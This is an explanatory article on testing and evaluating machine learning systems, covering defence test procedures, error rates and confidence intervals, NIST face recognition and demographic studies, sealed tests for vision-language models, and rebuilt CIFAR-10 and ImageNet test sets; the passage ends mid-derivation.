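# Testing and evaluating machine learning systems, from decision tools to language models

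## What testing and evaluating a machine learning system involves

Test and evaluation means finding out what a system does and whether it is fit for its use, with evidence that others can check. Testing is running the system under known conditions and recording what happens, and evaluation is then judging that record against what the user needs. Much of the practice developed around aircraft and weapons. It now also covers machine learning systems, which learn their behaviour from examples, unlike older programs that followed rules written by a person. These systems include face recognition, hospital alerts and the language models behind chatbots.

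### Why evaluators have to sample

Testers check ordinary software, such as a payroll program, against its written specification. The payroll specification gives the tax rate for each income band, so a tester can work out the correct deduction for any salary and compare it with the program's output. After reading the code and seeing that it treats all salaries within a band alike, the tester tries only one or two from each band, plus the salaries at the edges.

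No written specification exists for a program that finds cracks in turbine blades from photographs. An inspector can recognise a crack but cannot write down which arrangements of pixels show one. If she could, an engineer would code the rule directly, without machine learning. Developers instead gather photographs that inspectors have labelled, choose a mathematical model with perhaps millions of adjustable numbers (its parameters), and run a procedure that adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs mostly agree with the labels. The labels are the nearest thing to a specification, and they cover only the photographs in the collection.

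In software testing, a "test oracle" is whatever supplies the right answer for any given input. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* that a full oracle is often unavailable for learned systems, and that the usual measures of how thorough a software test is, such as the share of lines of code it ran, do not apply. A neural network runs more or less the same lines of code for every picture, but the values it computes differ.

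Testing every input is also infeasible. A black-and-white image of only 28 by 28 pixels has 2<sup>784</sup> possible versions, a number with 237 digits. Evaluators therefore test a sample, which would be less of a worry if behaviour changed smoothly between the tested points. An aircraft's behaviour mostly does, and engineers can use physics to anticipate the exceptions, such as speeds near that of sound. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that for most machine learning, no comparable theory predicts where performance will suddenly change. Standard experimental designs interpolate between tested points, so they tend to make a learned system look more predictable than it is.

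The officials' remedy is to assess average and worst-case performance separately. They would use a planned sample to estimate the average. For the worst case they recommend red teaming, in which people or programs try to make the system fail, and sometimes formal methods, which can prove mathematical bounds on a model's errors. Random tests can easily miss rare failures. If a system fails on one case in 10,000, a random test of 1,000 cases has only about a 10% chance of finding even one failure.

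### The defence origins of the field

The vocabulary of testing and evaluation comes from engineering and defence procurement. In 1951 the US Air Force set up the Air Force Test Center to put the testing of aircraft, missiles and other systems under one organisation, in part because it was losing too many aircraft to accidents. *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), which a National Academies committee wrote at the Air Force's request, describes the routine that followed. The office running a weapons programme writes a master plan with evaluation criteria, thresholds and decision points. Developmental testing then checks the design against its technical specifications and the contract, component by component and as a whole. In operational testing, representative users use the system in conditions as close as possible to combat, and testers measure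 whether those users can accomplish the mission with it. An aircraft that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing.

Engineers draw a related distinction between verification and validation. Verification establishes that a system meets its specification. Validation establishes that it serves its purpose, which a system can fail to do while meeting every line of the specification: think of a cockpit radio that nobody can operate in gloves. The Department of Defense extends both words to data. To verify a training set, testers check that it is correct, well formatted, large enough and free of tampering; to validate it, they ask whether it represents the missions and conditions the system will meet. (Machine learning researchers, confusingly, use "validation set" for the data with which developers tune a model during training. That is part of building the system and has little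 to do with validating it.)

A 2023 National Academies committee concluded that the old sequence of development followed by operational testing fails for machine learning. That sequence depends on development stopping at some point so that a finished system can go to the operational testers, but developers retrain a learned model whenever conditions shift, and each retraining produces a new system. The committee also listed other differences, including dependence on data that may be skewed or incomplete, outputs that are predictable only statistically, and attacks on the model itself. It called knowing which requirements to test against a fundamental and persistent challenge. It also found that, as of 2023, the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing such systems and had been improvising project by project.

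In December 2024, the Department of Defense issued *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational testing, which sorts data into four sets. Developers train the model on one set and tune it on another. They share a third, a test set, with the government's testers so that both sides score the model the same way. Developers never receive the fourth, an independent test set, which has no items in common with the other sets and includes inputs unlike those in training. The guidebook on developmental testing came out in February 2025, and the Department of Defense (2025) added a companion on autonomous systems that September. Separate offices issued the manual and the guidebook, so the division between operational and developmental testing that the committee wanted to dissolve remains, though both offices now tell testers to start early and continue after the system enters service. The manual also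 has a large gap, because it deals mainly with supervised learning, meaning learning from labelled examples, and leaves out generative AI until test procedures for it mature.

### From the claim to the decision

The rest of this section uses an invented example in which an air force wants to buy the crack-finding program and evaluators have 1,000 photographs to test it on.

Testing and evaluation begin with a claim specific enough to turn out false. "The program finds cracks" is too vague to test. A testable version is "On photographs that maintenance crews take at these two bases, the program misses at most 15% of cracked blades and flags at most 10% of sound ones." In *MLTEing Models*, Maffey, Cruickshank and colleagues (2023) proposed a process in which developers and the system's owners first negotiate requirements, then write down an acceptable range for each measurement, and only then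 collect evidence. The proposal was at an early stage and they had not yet tried it out empirically, but this order guards against choosing the standard after seeing the score.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality that its users say it measures. The air force wants fewer engine failures, but the test measures agreement with inspectors about photographs, and collecting more data will not fix this mismatch. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, similarly cautions that technical measures of a military AI system may not track its performance in operation.

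The next step is to choose a test sample. It should resemble the cases the model will be used on, and it should be new to the model, which can score well on its training examples by memorising them. Developers commonly set aside 10 to 30% of their data for testing. A stricter method is to seal the test data so that developers never see it. Computer vision researchers adopted a version of this for their public contests. According to the National Academies, the organisers of PASCAL VOC and later ImageNet withheld the test labels and scored entries on their own server. Sealing guards against memorisation and tuning to the test, but not against distribution shift, a difference between the test data and the data in use. If all the photographs, including the sealed ones, came from one well-lit hangar, the test would not show how the model performs in other conditions.

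The evaluators also need ground truth, the answer they treat as correct when they score the system. Here the ground truth is an inspector's label, and inspectors miss things. The numbers below show how much these misses matter.

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 blades have cracks according to the inspectors, and the program gives these results:

| | Cracked | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
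| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The false negative rate is the share of actual positives that the system misses, 20/100, or 20%. The share it catches, 80%, is called recall or the true positive rate. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that the system wrongly flags, 45/900, or 5%. Precision, or the positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are right, 80/125, or 64%. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 93.5%, but a program that never flagged anything would score 90%.

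The two error rates can carry over to a fleet with fewer cracks, because each is measured on cracked blades or sound blades alone, but the positive predictive value can't, because it also depends on how common cracks are. If only 1% of blades in service have cracks, then 10,000 of them include 100 cracked ones, of which the program catches 80, and 9,900 sound ones, of which it flags 495. Only 80 of the 575 flags are then right, which is 14%, compared with 64% in the test. Evaluators often add extra positives to a test so that they have enough to count, and the positive predictive value from such a test will be much higher than the one in service.

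Errors in the labels can change these results. Suppose 10 of the 45 "false alarms" were real cracks that the inspectors overlooked. The positive predictive value is then 90/125, or 72%, and the false negative rate drops to 20/110, or 18%. Correcting the labels on one photograph in a hundred raises the positive predictive value by eight percentage points.

Most classifiers produce a score, and the user picks a threshold above which the score counts as a yes. A lower threshold catches more cracked blades but also flags more sound ones. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it (the AUC) summarizes the curve in one number. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half,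 so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Suppose two cracked blades score 0.9 and 0.4, and three sound ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The cracked blade scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Because the AUC depends only on ranking, it doesn't measure whether the scores are accurate as probabilities. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If the scores are well calibrated, about 70% of the blades that get a score of 0.7 have cracks. Halving every score would ruin the calibration but leave the AUC unchanged. A program that gave each of the 1,000 blades a score of 0.10 would be perfectly calibrated on this sample, but it would be useless because its scores wouldn't separate cracked blades from sound ones.

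All these figures come from one sample, and another thousand photographs would give slightly different ones. To see how different, count each cracked blade as 1 if the program misses it and 0 if not. If the true miss rate is *p*, each such count has variance *p*(1−*p*), and the average of *n* independent counts has variance *p*(1−*p*)/*n*. The square root is the standard error:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

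Evaluators substitute the observed rate for the unknown *p*, which gives the false negative rate a standard error of $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8 / 100} = 0.04$. An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed rate, from 12% to 28%. If the evaluators repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true rate. The false positive rate has a standard error of 0.0073 and an interval from 3.6% to 6.4%. The positive predictive value has an interval from 56% to 72%.

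The *n* in the formula is the number of cases that the rate is a share of, so for the miss rate it is the 100 cracked blades, however large the whole test is. To halve the interval, the evaluators would need 400 cracked blades. The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. If the thousand photographs show 250 blades four times each, the interval should be wider than the formula gives. The formula breaks down when there are no errors, because it then gives a standard error of zero. A system that fails 1% of the time will still get through 300 trials without a failure about once in twenty attempts, so a clean run of 300 supports "probably under 1%" and nothing stronger. The interval covers only sampling error, not problems such as bad labels or photographs from the wrong hangar.

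The report should give the counts as well as the percentages, the source of the sample and the labels, the threshold, and the version of the program, so that a reader can redo these calculations. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) sets out a procedure developed at Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, in which the final report also covers how each weakness would affect the system's purpose and what might reduce the harm.

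The air force then has to decide whether to buy the system. The false positive rate meets the claim, since its whole interval lies below 10%. The miss rate was 20% against a promised 15%, but 15% lies inside the interval, so the air force may want to test more cracked blades before deciding. It could also ask for a lower threshold. For example, a lower threshold might catch 95 of the 100 cracks and flag 180 of the 900 sound blades. On the test set, that would mean 15 fewer misses and 135 more false alarms, which is worthwhile if a missed crack costs more than nine times as much as an unnecessary inspection. In a fleet where 1% of blades have cracks, the same change would produce 99 more false alarms for each extra crack found. The air force has to supply its own estimate of what an engine failure costs, because none of the measures in the table include it.

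### Who evaluates, and with what access

Developers test first and most, with full access to the system and an interest in a good result. Customers may test a system on their own cases before buying it. Governments test the systems they buy and sometimes those they regulate. A contractor can be an outside firm hired to do the testing, but in defence "contractor testing" means tests by the company building the system. Academics and journalists usually test without being invited, using whatever access they can get.

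Independent evaluation is done by people who neither built the system nor gain from a favourable result. Smith and colleagues justify it by pointing out that an assessor inside the development team risks her career, or at least her working relationships, by reporting bad news. The definition also excludes an outside firm that hopes for another contract from the developer, because that firm gains from a favourable result.

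Evaluators have different degrees of access to a system. At the least, an evaluator has records of the system's past decisions and can compare them with what happened afterwards. With black-box access, she can submit her own inputs and see the outputs, which is enough to compute every measure in the example if the outputs include scores as well as yes or no. White-box access lets her examine the model's parameters and the computations between input and output. An evaluator may have access to the model but not to its training data. Sandia's assessors want to inspect those data and compare them with data from the place of use. They would also read the source code and, where possible, retrain the model. An evaluator with black-box access might find that the crack detector fails on wet blades. If she also had the training photographs, she could see that none of them shows a wet blade and guess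 what else is missing.

Official testers do not get all this automatically. Seif and colleagues describe a standoff in which the company owns the training data and the military has mission data too sensitive to share. The Department of Defense now requires programme managers to obtain training data and model specifications for testers, and it wants this access written into contracts. Outside testers have no such contracts, and evaluators and AI companies disagree about how much access outside testers need.

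### What changes with language models

A language model is a learned system that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces text in reply. Its developers train it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, then usually train it further to follow instructions. The sequence from claim to decision still applies, but several of its steps become harder. Because output is open-ended, two good summaries of the same novel may share hardly a sentence, so ground truth becomes a reference answer, a marking scheme or a judge, each with errors of its own. There is also no fixed task. People use these models for work that nobody trained them to do, and the Department of Defense, which in early 2025 described the testing of generative AI as still in its infancy, notes that testers may have to find out which tasks a model is reliable for as well as how well it does each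 one. Without a defined task there is no defined population of cases to sample from, so interpreting a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, depends even more on construct validity. The same question in slightly different words can also draw a different answer, and many models generate text partly at random, so even an identical prompt may not produce the same reply twice. An evaluator who asks each of 1,000 questions once has sampled only one phrasing and one reply for each. If she repeats the questions, statistical models for benchmarks can estimate this source of variation separately.

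## Face recognition tests at the US standards institute

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government agency for measurement and technical standards, runs an ongoing public test of face recognition software. Developers submit their programs, and NIST runs them on photographs the developers have never seen and publishes every result under the developer's name. NIST keeps its test data more secret than the ImageNet contest did, where entrants had the test pictures but not the labels. The test depends on developers being willing to hand over their programs.

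### How the test works

The programme goes back to FERET (Face Recognition Technology), a 1990s research effort that produced a shared database of faces and a series of evaluations to track algorithms' progress. NIST designed a successor, the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT), which covered commercial products and prototypes, to help government and police agencies decide where and how to use them. According to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*, the agency has since split FRVT in two. The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) tests software that establishes who someone is, and a sister programme tests software that extracts other information from a face image, such as the person's age.

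A developer submits a finished program, which NIST neither trains nor tunes. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, point out that buyers do not usually adapt the software to their own photographs either. The program compares photographs and returns similarity scores. The comparisons should come in random order, so that the program can't work out which pairs show the same person. If a program fails to find a face in a picture, NIST gives the comparison a similarity of zero, which counts as a miss when the two pictures show the same person. Without that rule, a developer could lower its miss rate by having the program reject difficult pictures.

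The photographs come mostly from government files and stay at NIST, so developers cannot train or test on them. NIST (2020) notes one partial exception, a set of images drawn from the internet. Developers might have collected some of the same images, although they do not know which ones NIST uses. Repeated testing can also weaken the protection that secrecy provides. Developers can learn a little about the hidden photographs from each published score, and a developer who could submit a new version every day might end up tuning to them without ever seeing one. Limits on submissions slow this down. Under the rules in NIST (2021), a developer could enter the search test once every four months.

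Ground truth is more certain here than in the crack-finding example because two photographs either show the same person or they don't, and their records usually show which. Test sets can still contain mistakes, and in March 2020 NIST revised its mugshot results after removing some images that should not have been included.

### Two kinds of matching and two kinds of error

One-to-one matching, or verification, tests whether two photographs show the same person, as when a phone checks its owner's face. One-to-many matching, or identification, looks for one face (the probe) in a collection (the gallery), such as mugshots or visa photographs. In both cases the program converts each photograph into a list of numbers, compares the lists and produces a similarity score. Scores above a set threshold count as matches.

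In one-to-one matching, testers call the false positive rate the false match rate (FMR), the share of comparisons between different people that score at or above the threshold. They call the false negative rate the false non-match rate, the share of comparisons between two photographs of the same person that score below it. For searches, the equivalent of the FMR is the false positive identification rate (FPIR), the share of searches for people not in the gallery that return someone at or above the threshold. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to return them.

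Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, so testers set it to give a chosen false match rate and compare how many true matches each program misses. *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024), in the trade publication ID Tech, reported that software from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of people in the gallery at a false positive identification rate of 0.001. The article described this as identifying people correctly 99.85% of the time, but that figure applies only to people in the gallery. When the person is not in the gallery, one search in 1,000 returns a stranger.

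Operators use false match rates from about one in 100 down to one in a million, and measuring the low rates takes many comparisons. Supporting a claim of under one in a million takes at least three million comparisons without a false match, just as a claim of under 1% needed 300 trials without an error. Photographs make it easy to get enough comparisons, because a thousand pictures of one set of people and a thousand of another give a million pairs. In one experiment, Grother and colleagues compared 442,019 photographs with 441,517 others, which produced 195 billion scores per algorithm. The scores are not independent, because each photograph is used in more than 400,000 of them, so the uncertainty is larger than it would be with 195 billion independent scores.

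The false match rate also depends on which strangers the testers pair up. Evaluators used to pair people at random, and most random pairs are easy to tell apart because they differ in sex, age or ancestry. Grother and colleagues show that the rate rises as they restrict the pairs to people of the same sex, age group and country of birth. They also cite a study for the US Department of Homeland Security in which pairing people of the same age, sex and race raised one leading commercial algorithm's false match rate about a hundredfold compared with random pairing. Someone who borrows a passport will presumably choose one whose photograph looks roughly like them, so a test with random pairs makes a border gate seem safer than it is.

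### The 2019 study of demographic differences

NIST had reported on demographic differences in one-to-one matching about once a month since 2017, using fairly small sets of photographs. For the 2019 study, Grother and colleagues ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from four US government collections: mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. The first three comply well with photographic standards, but the border photographs do not, because time and surroundings at the crossing are constrained. Only the mugshots had race labels. For the other images, the researchers used country of birth as a stand-in for race, which is reasonable for the 24 countries they included because those countries have relatively little long-distance immigration.

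Most systems in use apply one threshold to everybody, so a demographic study should compare groups at the same threshold. Suppose that at one threshold a program falsely matches one pair in 100,000 in group A and one in 10,000 in group B. If a researcher raises the threshold for group B until its rate is also one in 100,000, and then compares misses, her results leave out the tenfold gap in false matches. They also overstate the misses group B would meet in practice, because the real system would not use the higher threshold. Grother and colleagues found that most academic studies set a separate threshold for each group. Their own study held the threshold fixed and reported both errors for each group.

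False positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually varied by a factor of less than 3. On the immigration applications, false positives were most common among people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and least common among people born in Eastern Europe. On the mugshots, false positive rates were highest for American Indians and also high for African Americans and Asians. With most algorithms, women had two to five times the false positive rate of men. Children and the elderly had higher rates than middle-aged adults.

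No group consistently had the most false negatives. On mugshots, black people had the lowest false negative rates of any group. On the border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates. The authors attribute the difference to image quality, since police take mugshots with equipment and lighting standardised to work for both dark and light skin. They also caution that the mugshot result might reflect how much time had passed between a person's two photographs, because faces age.

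Algorithms differed so widely that the institute declined to average their results, comparing it to averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami. Miss rates ran from below 0.5% to above 10%. Several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, the reverse of the usual pattern, which suggests that the make-up of the training photographs matters. In one-to-many searches, accurate programs from a few developers, including Idemia and NEC, showed no detectable differences in false positives between demographic groups. The institute advised each operator to test its own algorithm on its own photographs.

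Grother and colleagues could not establish why the differences arise. They did not relate errors to skin tone and had no access to the training data. They also left out surveillance video, photographs from the internet, and the people who review a program's suggestions.

In 2019, NIST also acknowledged that developers entering the test mainly wanted to lower their overall miss rates, and it planned to start reporting results in a way that would push them towards equal false positive rates. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, with tables last updated on 5 March 2025, does roughly that. The false positive table covers 50 groups (five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes) and compares people only with others in their own group. For each algorithm, NIST sets the threshold that gives an overall false match rate of 0.00003, then lists the rates of the best and worst groups and the ratio between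 them. The false negative table compares airport entry photographs with good portraits, but at a threshold that gives a false match rate of 0.00001. Because the thresholds differ, a reader can't combine the tables to see both error rates that one group would face in one system. NIST had asked researchers in 2019 to report both.

Vendors now advertise their NIST results, including those on fairness. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a biometrics company, claimed first place in NIST's search of a gallery of 12 million people, over 40% fewer errors than its own 2025 entry on visa and border photographs, and "top tier" fairness in false positives. It also said customers could be confident of complying with the most demanding AI regulations. A NIST ranking cannot establish regulatory compliance, and NIST says that naming a product in its reports does not imply endorsement.

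### From one comparison to a search of 100,000 faces

A false match rate of one in a million sounds negligible, and for unlocking a phone it nearly is. A search repeats the risk for every face in the gallery. Suppose the person in the probe photograph is not among the gallery's *N* people. If the program makes *N* separate comparisons, each has a probability of 1−FMR of staying below the threshold, and the search comes back empty only if all of them do. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the result, known as the binomial model:

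$$FPIR = 1-(1-FMR)^N$$

With a gallery of 100,000 and a false match rate of one in a million, about 9.5% of such searches return at least one wrong person. For a group with ten times that false match rate, about 63% do. The expected number of wrong people per search rises tenfold, from 0.1 to 1, but the share of searches with a false positive rises less because a search that returns several wrong people counts only once.

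The model assumes that the program makes *N* separate comparisons. Most search algorithms do, according to NIST, but a significant minority do not. Some adjust their scores to keep the false positive rate about the same however large the gallery is, which also shrinks the differences between groups. For those, evaluators have to run actual searches and count the false positives.

The model also assumes that the comparisons are independent and carry the same risk. In practice, all the comparisons in a search use the same probe photograph, and some faces resemble many others. Suppose the average false match rate is still one in a million, but all the false matches fall on a tenth of the population, whose own rate is ten in a million. Then 63% of searches for people in that tenth produce a false match, and no other searches do. That is 6.3% of all searches, compared with the 9.5% the model predicts.

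Finally, a single false match rate has to hold across the whole gallery. NIST's fuller version gives each pair of groups its own rate. For a person from group *i*, and a gallery with *n<sub>j</sub>* people from each group *j*, it becomes

$$FPIR_i = 1-\prod_j (1-FMR_{ij})^{n_j}$$

In a hypothetical group, members falsely match one another at a rate of ten in a million and falsely match everyone else at one in a million. With a gallery of 100,000 people, a search for a group member who is not in it returns a false match about 24% of the time if the group makes up 20% of the gallery, about 47% if it makes up 60%, and 63% if it makes up the whole gallery. The number of people wrongly flagged also depends on how often the operator searches for members of each group, which the algorithm does not determine.

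### An audit from outside

NIST tests the programs that developers choose to submit, and in 2019 some of those were prototypes not yet on sale. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru instead tested commercial products that guess a person's sex from a single photograph. They used the public interfaces open to any customer, so they needed no permission from the companies, and the companies could not choose which version was tested. The products performed poorly on darker-skinned women. For a 2019 follow-up, *Actionable Auditing*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the companies named in the first audit and added two that it had not covered. The companies named in the first audit had narrowed the accuracy gap between groups, while the two new ones lagged behind. That comparison gives some reason to think that the publicity helped, though companies may also have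 been improving for other reasons.

News reports and campaigners often cited the audit as proof that face recognition is biased. Grother and colleagues object that it didn't test face recognition. A program that guesses sex assigns a single photograph to one of its built-in categories. A recognition program compares two photographs and has no built-in notion of any particular person, so the features of both people affect the result. An error rate for one kind of program therefore can't stand in for an error rate for the other. This is a problem of construct validity, more in how people used the study than in the study itself. The causes of the differences the audit found are also in dispute. Some suspected that the test photographs underexposed dark skin. IBM, whose product had done badly, released a better version and reported that skin type alone had a minimal effect on its classifier,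 though the company had an interest in that result. Grother and colleagues still took the audits as a warning that group membership can matter a great deal to software that processes faces, and that developers vary a great deal in how well their software performs.

### What laboratory accuracy leaves out

By 2019 the best algorithms were very accurate on good photographs. NIST reported that they failed to rank the right person first in only about one in 1,000 searches of galleries of 12 million people. In the same report, NIST warned that for at least 5% of images the right person often came first with a score too weak to distinguish the match from a false one, so a human had to decide.

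Police investigators often use no threshold. Instead, the program returns a fixed number of candidates, such as the 50 most similar faces, and a person reviews them. The false positive identification rate is then 100%, because every search for someone outside the gallery returns 50 wrong candidates. Grother and colleagues observe that differences in the algorithm's false positive rates then stop mattering, and the reviewer's judgement matters instead. They cite evidence that people vary in how well they compare faces and that some do it poorly.

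*Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after face recognition errors, as of March 2026. Most of the people arrested were Black. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit, after a program matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. The picture was too poor to expect a reliable identification, and the police arrested him without corroborating evidence. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police held her for 11 hours over a carjacking, although video showed the suspect was not pregnant. A white grandmother from Tennessee spent nearly six months in jail over a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited.

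Nine cases do not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many searches police ran or how many wrong arrests went undocumented. The New York police alone made 2,878 arrests resulting from face recognition in their first five years of using it. But the cases do show where the laboratory results stop applying. A better algorithm might have helped with some of these pictures, but it would not have made an officer check whether the suspect was pregnant. In some cases police steered witnesses towards confirming the program's suggestion, so the confirmation was not independent evidence. The Federation of American Scientists is also sceptical of relying on a human check alone, since the programs are often more accurate than people and tend to fail on pictures that people find hard too.

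The choice of location can add to the problem, as it did at the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. Between 2012 and 2020 the company used face recognition, mainly in non-white neighbourhoods, to spot suspected shoplifters. It relied on poor photographs and badly trained staff. Employees confronted customers because of false matches and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators later barred the company from using the technology in its stores for five years, noting higher false positive rates in stores that served mostly Black and Asian communities. Because of where Rite Aid placed the cameras, those communities would have faced more false accusations even if the algorithm had made errors at the same rate for everyone.

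### Sealed tests for vision-language models

In July 2026 NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which applies the sealed-data method to a newer kind of model. Its first three tasks are for vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and reply in text. NIST seals the data to prevent contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data.

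NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* is open to any model that can work with its programming interface, provided the owner accepts the participation agreement. It has two kinds of participant. Data providers contribute a task and an original dataset that nobody else can obtain, and learn how well good models do on it. Model providers submit models and learn how they compare. NIST posts every submitted system's result with the name of the organisation that entered it. NIST (2026) plans to grow the programme in four phases to hundreds of tasks, datasets and fields, and will test models in the order they arrive.

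The evaluation period began in August 2026. By the middle of that month, NIST's *AITE Test Results* covered only one model, an unnamed example that NIST had used to set up the tests. Lower scores are better on all three tasks.

| Task | Test items | Example model's score (95% interval) | Score for giving the same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | 641 images | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) | 0.22 or less |
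| Genome variants | 10,000 images | 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) | 0.50 |
| Public safety | 3,000 sets of three video frames | 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) | 0.01 or 1, depending on the scale |

Quantum dots are tiny semiconductor structures that trap single electrons. In NIST's *Quantum Dot Control* (2026), the model is given part of a measurement diagram and outputs the probabilities that it shows no dot, one dot or two. An algorithm based on known physics produced the labels, and four experts checked them. The score is the average squared difference between the model's probabilities and the labels. A program that always gave each option a probability of one third would score at most 0.22, and the example model did worse than that.

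In the genome task, the model receives an image of DNA sequencing data and a list of supposed variants, and must decide whether the list is entirely correct. The score in NIST's *Human Genome Variant Curation* (2026) is the average of the two error rates. A program that always answered yes would score 0.50, because one error rate would be 0 and the other 1. The example model's whole interval lies above 0.50, so reversing each of its answers would have improved its score. NIST deliberately chose difficult regions of the genome, which could explain a score near 0.50 but not one reliably worse.

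The public safety score, 0.069, is harder to interpret. The model receives the start, middle and end of a possible incident and classifies whether an emergency is taking place. NIST's *Public Safety Visual Event Recognition* (2026) weights a false alarm 20 times as heavily as a miss and assumes that 1% of cases are real emergencies. That weighting suits a dispatcher with too many cameras to watch, but another city might well give misses more weight. The specification defines both a raw cost and a normalised cost, in which never raising an alarm scores 1, and NIST's results page doesn't state which one it reports. If the score is the raw cost, the model raised a false alarm on about one in 300 of the sets without an emergency, and its cost was about seven times that of a program that never raised an alarm. If it is the normalised cost, the model missed about 7% of the emergencies and raised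 no false alarms, since a single one would have added at least 0.66 to the score.

Sealing the test photographs worked for face recognition because NIST had the program and could run it where the photographs were kept. Outsiders can use many leading language models only through the owners' servers, so an evaluator has to send the test pictures and questions to the company being tested. The material is new to the model on the first run, so the first score is still free of memorisation, and the evaluator keeps the answers. But the company could keep the questions, pay experts to answer them and train its next model on the result. NIST promises to protect data and models as controlled unclassified information, the US government's category for sensitive material that is not secret, but that promise covers only NIST's own handling. A company's use of the questions would depend on the terms it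 has agreed to, and an outside evaluator would have trouble checking it. The evaluator also can't be sure that the model being tested is the one customers get, or that it will be the same one next month.

After the first run, such a test gives about as much protection as ImageNet did, since the answers are hidden but the questions are exposed. An evaluator who wants more protection can write new questions for each round, which is expensive when four physicists have to check the labels. Alternatively, the evaluator can persuade the company to let the model run on the evaluator's own machines.

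## New test sets for image classifiers and language models

Most benchmarks are public, answers included, and nobody can seal a test that is already on the internet. Researchers can still make a second test by the same recipe and see whether published models do as well on it. Two image benchmarks were obvious candidates. In CIFAR-10, a model sorts tiny pictures into ten classes. The contest version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger photographs. By 2018, researchers had competed on both for almost ten years, always on the same pictures. (For ImageNet, "test set" below means the validation set of 50,000 pictures with public labels, which most researchers used because the official test labels are secret.)

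A researcher who tries 50 versions of a model on one set of test images and publishes the best has selected partly for luck on those images. This is called adaptive overfitting. If a whole field had done this for a decade, its steadily rising scores might reflect little more than a closer fit to a few thousand photographs.

### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new CIFAR-10 test set and found that accuracy fell by 4 to 10 percentage points for a broad range of models. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), they tested more models and added ImageNet.

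For CIFAR-10, the researchers drew new pictures from the same collection as the old ones, matched the mix of search keywords within each class, and had two graduate students do the job of the original paid labellers. For ImageNet, they returned to the photo site Flickr and took only photographs uploaded in roughly the same period as the originals, because cars and mobile phones have changed over the years. Like the ImageNet project, they hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks. Each worker saw a grid of 48 pictures and ticked those that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who ticked it is the picture's selection frequency. The grids also contained some of the original test pictures, so the researchers could estimate selection frequencies for the old set and pick new pictures to match. The new test sets contain 2,000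 pictures for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

Every model did worse on the new pictures, with accuracy falling by 3 to 15 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 for ImageNet.

| Benchmark | Model | Old test set | New test set | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model tested | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
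| ImageNet | PNASNet (best model tested) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

Top-5 accuracy is a looser measure that counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the model's five best guesses. On that measure, the best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 96% to 90%. Winners of the ImageNet contest had reached 89% in 2013 and 93% in 2014, so the drop was equal to about five years of progress.

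The ranking barely moved, though. PNASNet slipped from first to third, ResNet-152 stayed 21st and AlexNet stayed 64th. A straight line predicts the new ImageNet scores well from the old ones:

$$acc_{new} = 1.11 \cdot acc_{old} - 20.2\%$$

A model that scored ten points higher on the old test therefore scored about eleven points higher on the new one. On CIFAR-10, the slope was 1.69.

### Overfitting or harder pictures

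Recht and colleagues split the change in a model's error rate into three parts. Let $L_S$ and $L_{S'}$ be its error rates on the old and new test sets. Let $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ be the rates it would have on an unlimited supply of pictures gathered the old way and the new way. Then

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

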